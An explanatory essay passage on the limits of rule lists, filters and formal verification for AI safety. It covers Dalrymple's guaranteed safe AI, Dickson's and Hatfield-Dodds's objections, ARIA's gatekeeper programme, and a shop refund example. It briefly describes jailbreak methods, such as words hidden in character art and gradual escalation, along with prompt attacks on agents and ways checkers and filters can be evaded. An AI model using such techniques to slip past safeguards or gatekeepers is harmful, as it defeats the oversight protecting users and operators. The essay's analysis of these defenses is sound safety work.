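A sound rulebook cannot certify this program as safe, because the program would perform the action once certified. The program's search for a certification therefore never ends, so the program is safe even though the rulebook omits it. Someone could add the program to the rulebook, but the longer rulebook would omit another safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. Vassilev told NIST that adding statements to a set of rules only makes the problem happen again. That is true of these rulebooks, but each one errs only by refusing a safe program and never certifies a harmful one.

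For open-ended chatbots, the case against relying on a fixed list is mainly empirical. Vassilev cites attacks that hide a forbidden word in a picture made of keyboard characters, attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, and a study in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. NIST recommends that operators keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and plan for recovery, so that each new attack costs more than attackers can spend. That advice is reasonable whether or not the theorem supports it.

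A checker's low average error rate is little protection against someone who knows how the checker works. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and ran each for a limited number of steps to see whether it performed the forbidden action. A limit of 128 steps was enough to catch every program known to be unsafe. In another test, Pérez-Acle wrote programs that run a given checker on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Seven checkers did not run programs for the full time allowed, and each was wrong about the program written against it at all eight time limits.

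*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* assumes that cryptographers can build time-lock puzzles, which nobody can open without a set amount of computation. Under this assumption, it proves that some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones, and that some have harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones.

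### Guaranteed safe AI

A gate can also judge an output by its effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of systems with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

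Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund a $40 kettle and also disputes the payment with the bank. The customer may get $40 from each. No condition on the shop's own refunds rules this out, but a specification that no customer gets back more than they paid does, provided that the world model includes bank disputes. If its designers forgot disputes, the verifier could prove that the system is safe and the customer would still get $80. The question is now whether the world model is complete, rather than whether the list of conditions is.

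A world model can include uncertainty. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so a guarantee for a long period needs a very accurate model.

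They also rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts. A level 7 specification would be a complete list for every purpose. Engineers working on controllers for robots and other machines routinely specify far more limited properties, such as avoiding collisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for that measure.

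### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance for internal bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so verifying the software guaranteed nothing about the other 80%.

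Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove that a chatbot's replies will never spread misinformation. The developer would have to model everyone who might read a reply and everything they might do with it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. The shop has the same difficulty with TRUTH on a smaller scale.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that could not, so it does not have to predict exactly what will happen. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for instance, they propose checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which does not require simulating a whole body. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. One commenter on Dickson's post adds that the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as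 proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

This reply answers the objection that models must be exact, but the guarantee still covers only the kinds of harm someone has listed. Dickson points out that a DNA sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a human cell's DNA, which a check for viral entry would not rule out.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers study the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can challenge an explicit assumption more easily, but it can still be false.

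Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even small language models have far too many parameters for formal tools to verify. This objection is weaker against a system that treats the model as a black box and verifies each output, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues allow.

The two sides partly agree. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of several approaches, and some supporters accept that natural language is too open for formal safety specifications. These supporters recommend formal verification for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. Critics respond that supporters use closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of the danger from AI lies in domains that people can model.

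Dickson expected AI to give major help with serious threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving, but mainly doubted that it would help with modelling and specification. AI has since made proofs about software much easier to produce, as Claude's work on 123 libraries shows. Those proofs do not resolve Dickson's doubt, because the software and the processor design they describe are already formal systems.

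### ARIA's gatekeeper programme

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple led the programme, which also aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

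The programme has since cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved from that plan to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" than before.

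The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. It now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

Neither reason for the change implies that a gatekeeper cannot work. But while a verified firewall would be evidence about software security, it would not show that a gatekeeper can control a powerful agent that performs many kinds of tasks.

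### Narrow tasks and open conversation

Designers have argued successfully that a list of conditions is complete where they could define an acceptable result in terms of the machine itself. Linux lets users run small extensions, called eBPF programs, inside its kernel, the core that controls the computer. Pérez-Acle notes that the eBPF verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. The US defence research agency DARPA tested formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by a red team. In these cases, meeting the conditions is almost the whole purpose, as in chess. An extension that reads only the memory it is allowed to read is acceptable for protecting memory, even if it is useless.

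Pérez-Acle also advises that rules for programs should require a visible action, such as publishing a signed approval before acting. A finite record can then show that the program complied, whereas a rule that it must never do something needs a monitor, a time limit or a gate that also rejects some safe programs. The shop could require a staff approval number for every unusual refund. Code can check the number, but not whether the employee looked at the case.

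The shop could make its task narrow enough for an argument by cases. Suppose the assistant may refund an item only after the warehouse has scanned the return. The amount must equal the price paid for the item, the money must go to the original card, and the order must have no earlier refund for the item and no open bank dispute. The message must be the approved sentence "We have refunded [amount] to [payment method]", filled in after the shop has sent the payment. All other requests go to staff. Anyone who doubts that these rules allow only refunds that are owed can look for an exception, such as a return that arrives damaged, and the shop can add a rule for it. The argument also depends on accurate scans and an up-to-date payment log.

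Even approved sentences can mislead if the assistant uses them to answer questions. "You can return items within 30 days" may be true in general, but it is the wrong answer for a customer asking about a personalised mug that the shop does not take back. To prevent this, the staff who approved the sentence would have had to consider every question the assistant might use it to answer.

Nobody can list all the cases that arise in open conversation. Whether a reply is acceptable depends on what the person asked, what they already believe and what they do next, and none of this appears in the text of the reply. Developers can add a condition for each harm they discover, but this does not show that the remaining outputs are acceptable. A search that finds no further harm is evidence only about the requests it covered.

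The shop can still offer free-form chat if the model that talks to customers has no access to the refund tool and the narrow system handles payments. No customer message could then make the chat model issue a refund, but the model could still give customers false information about the shop's policies, as Air Canada's chatbot did.
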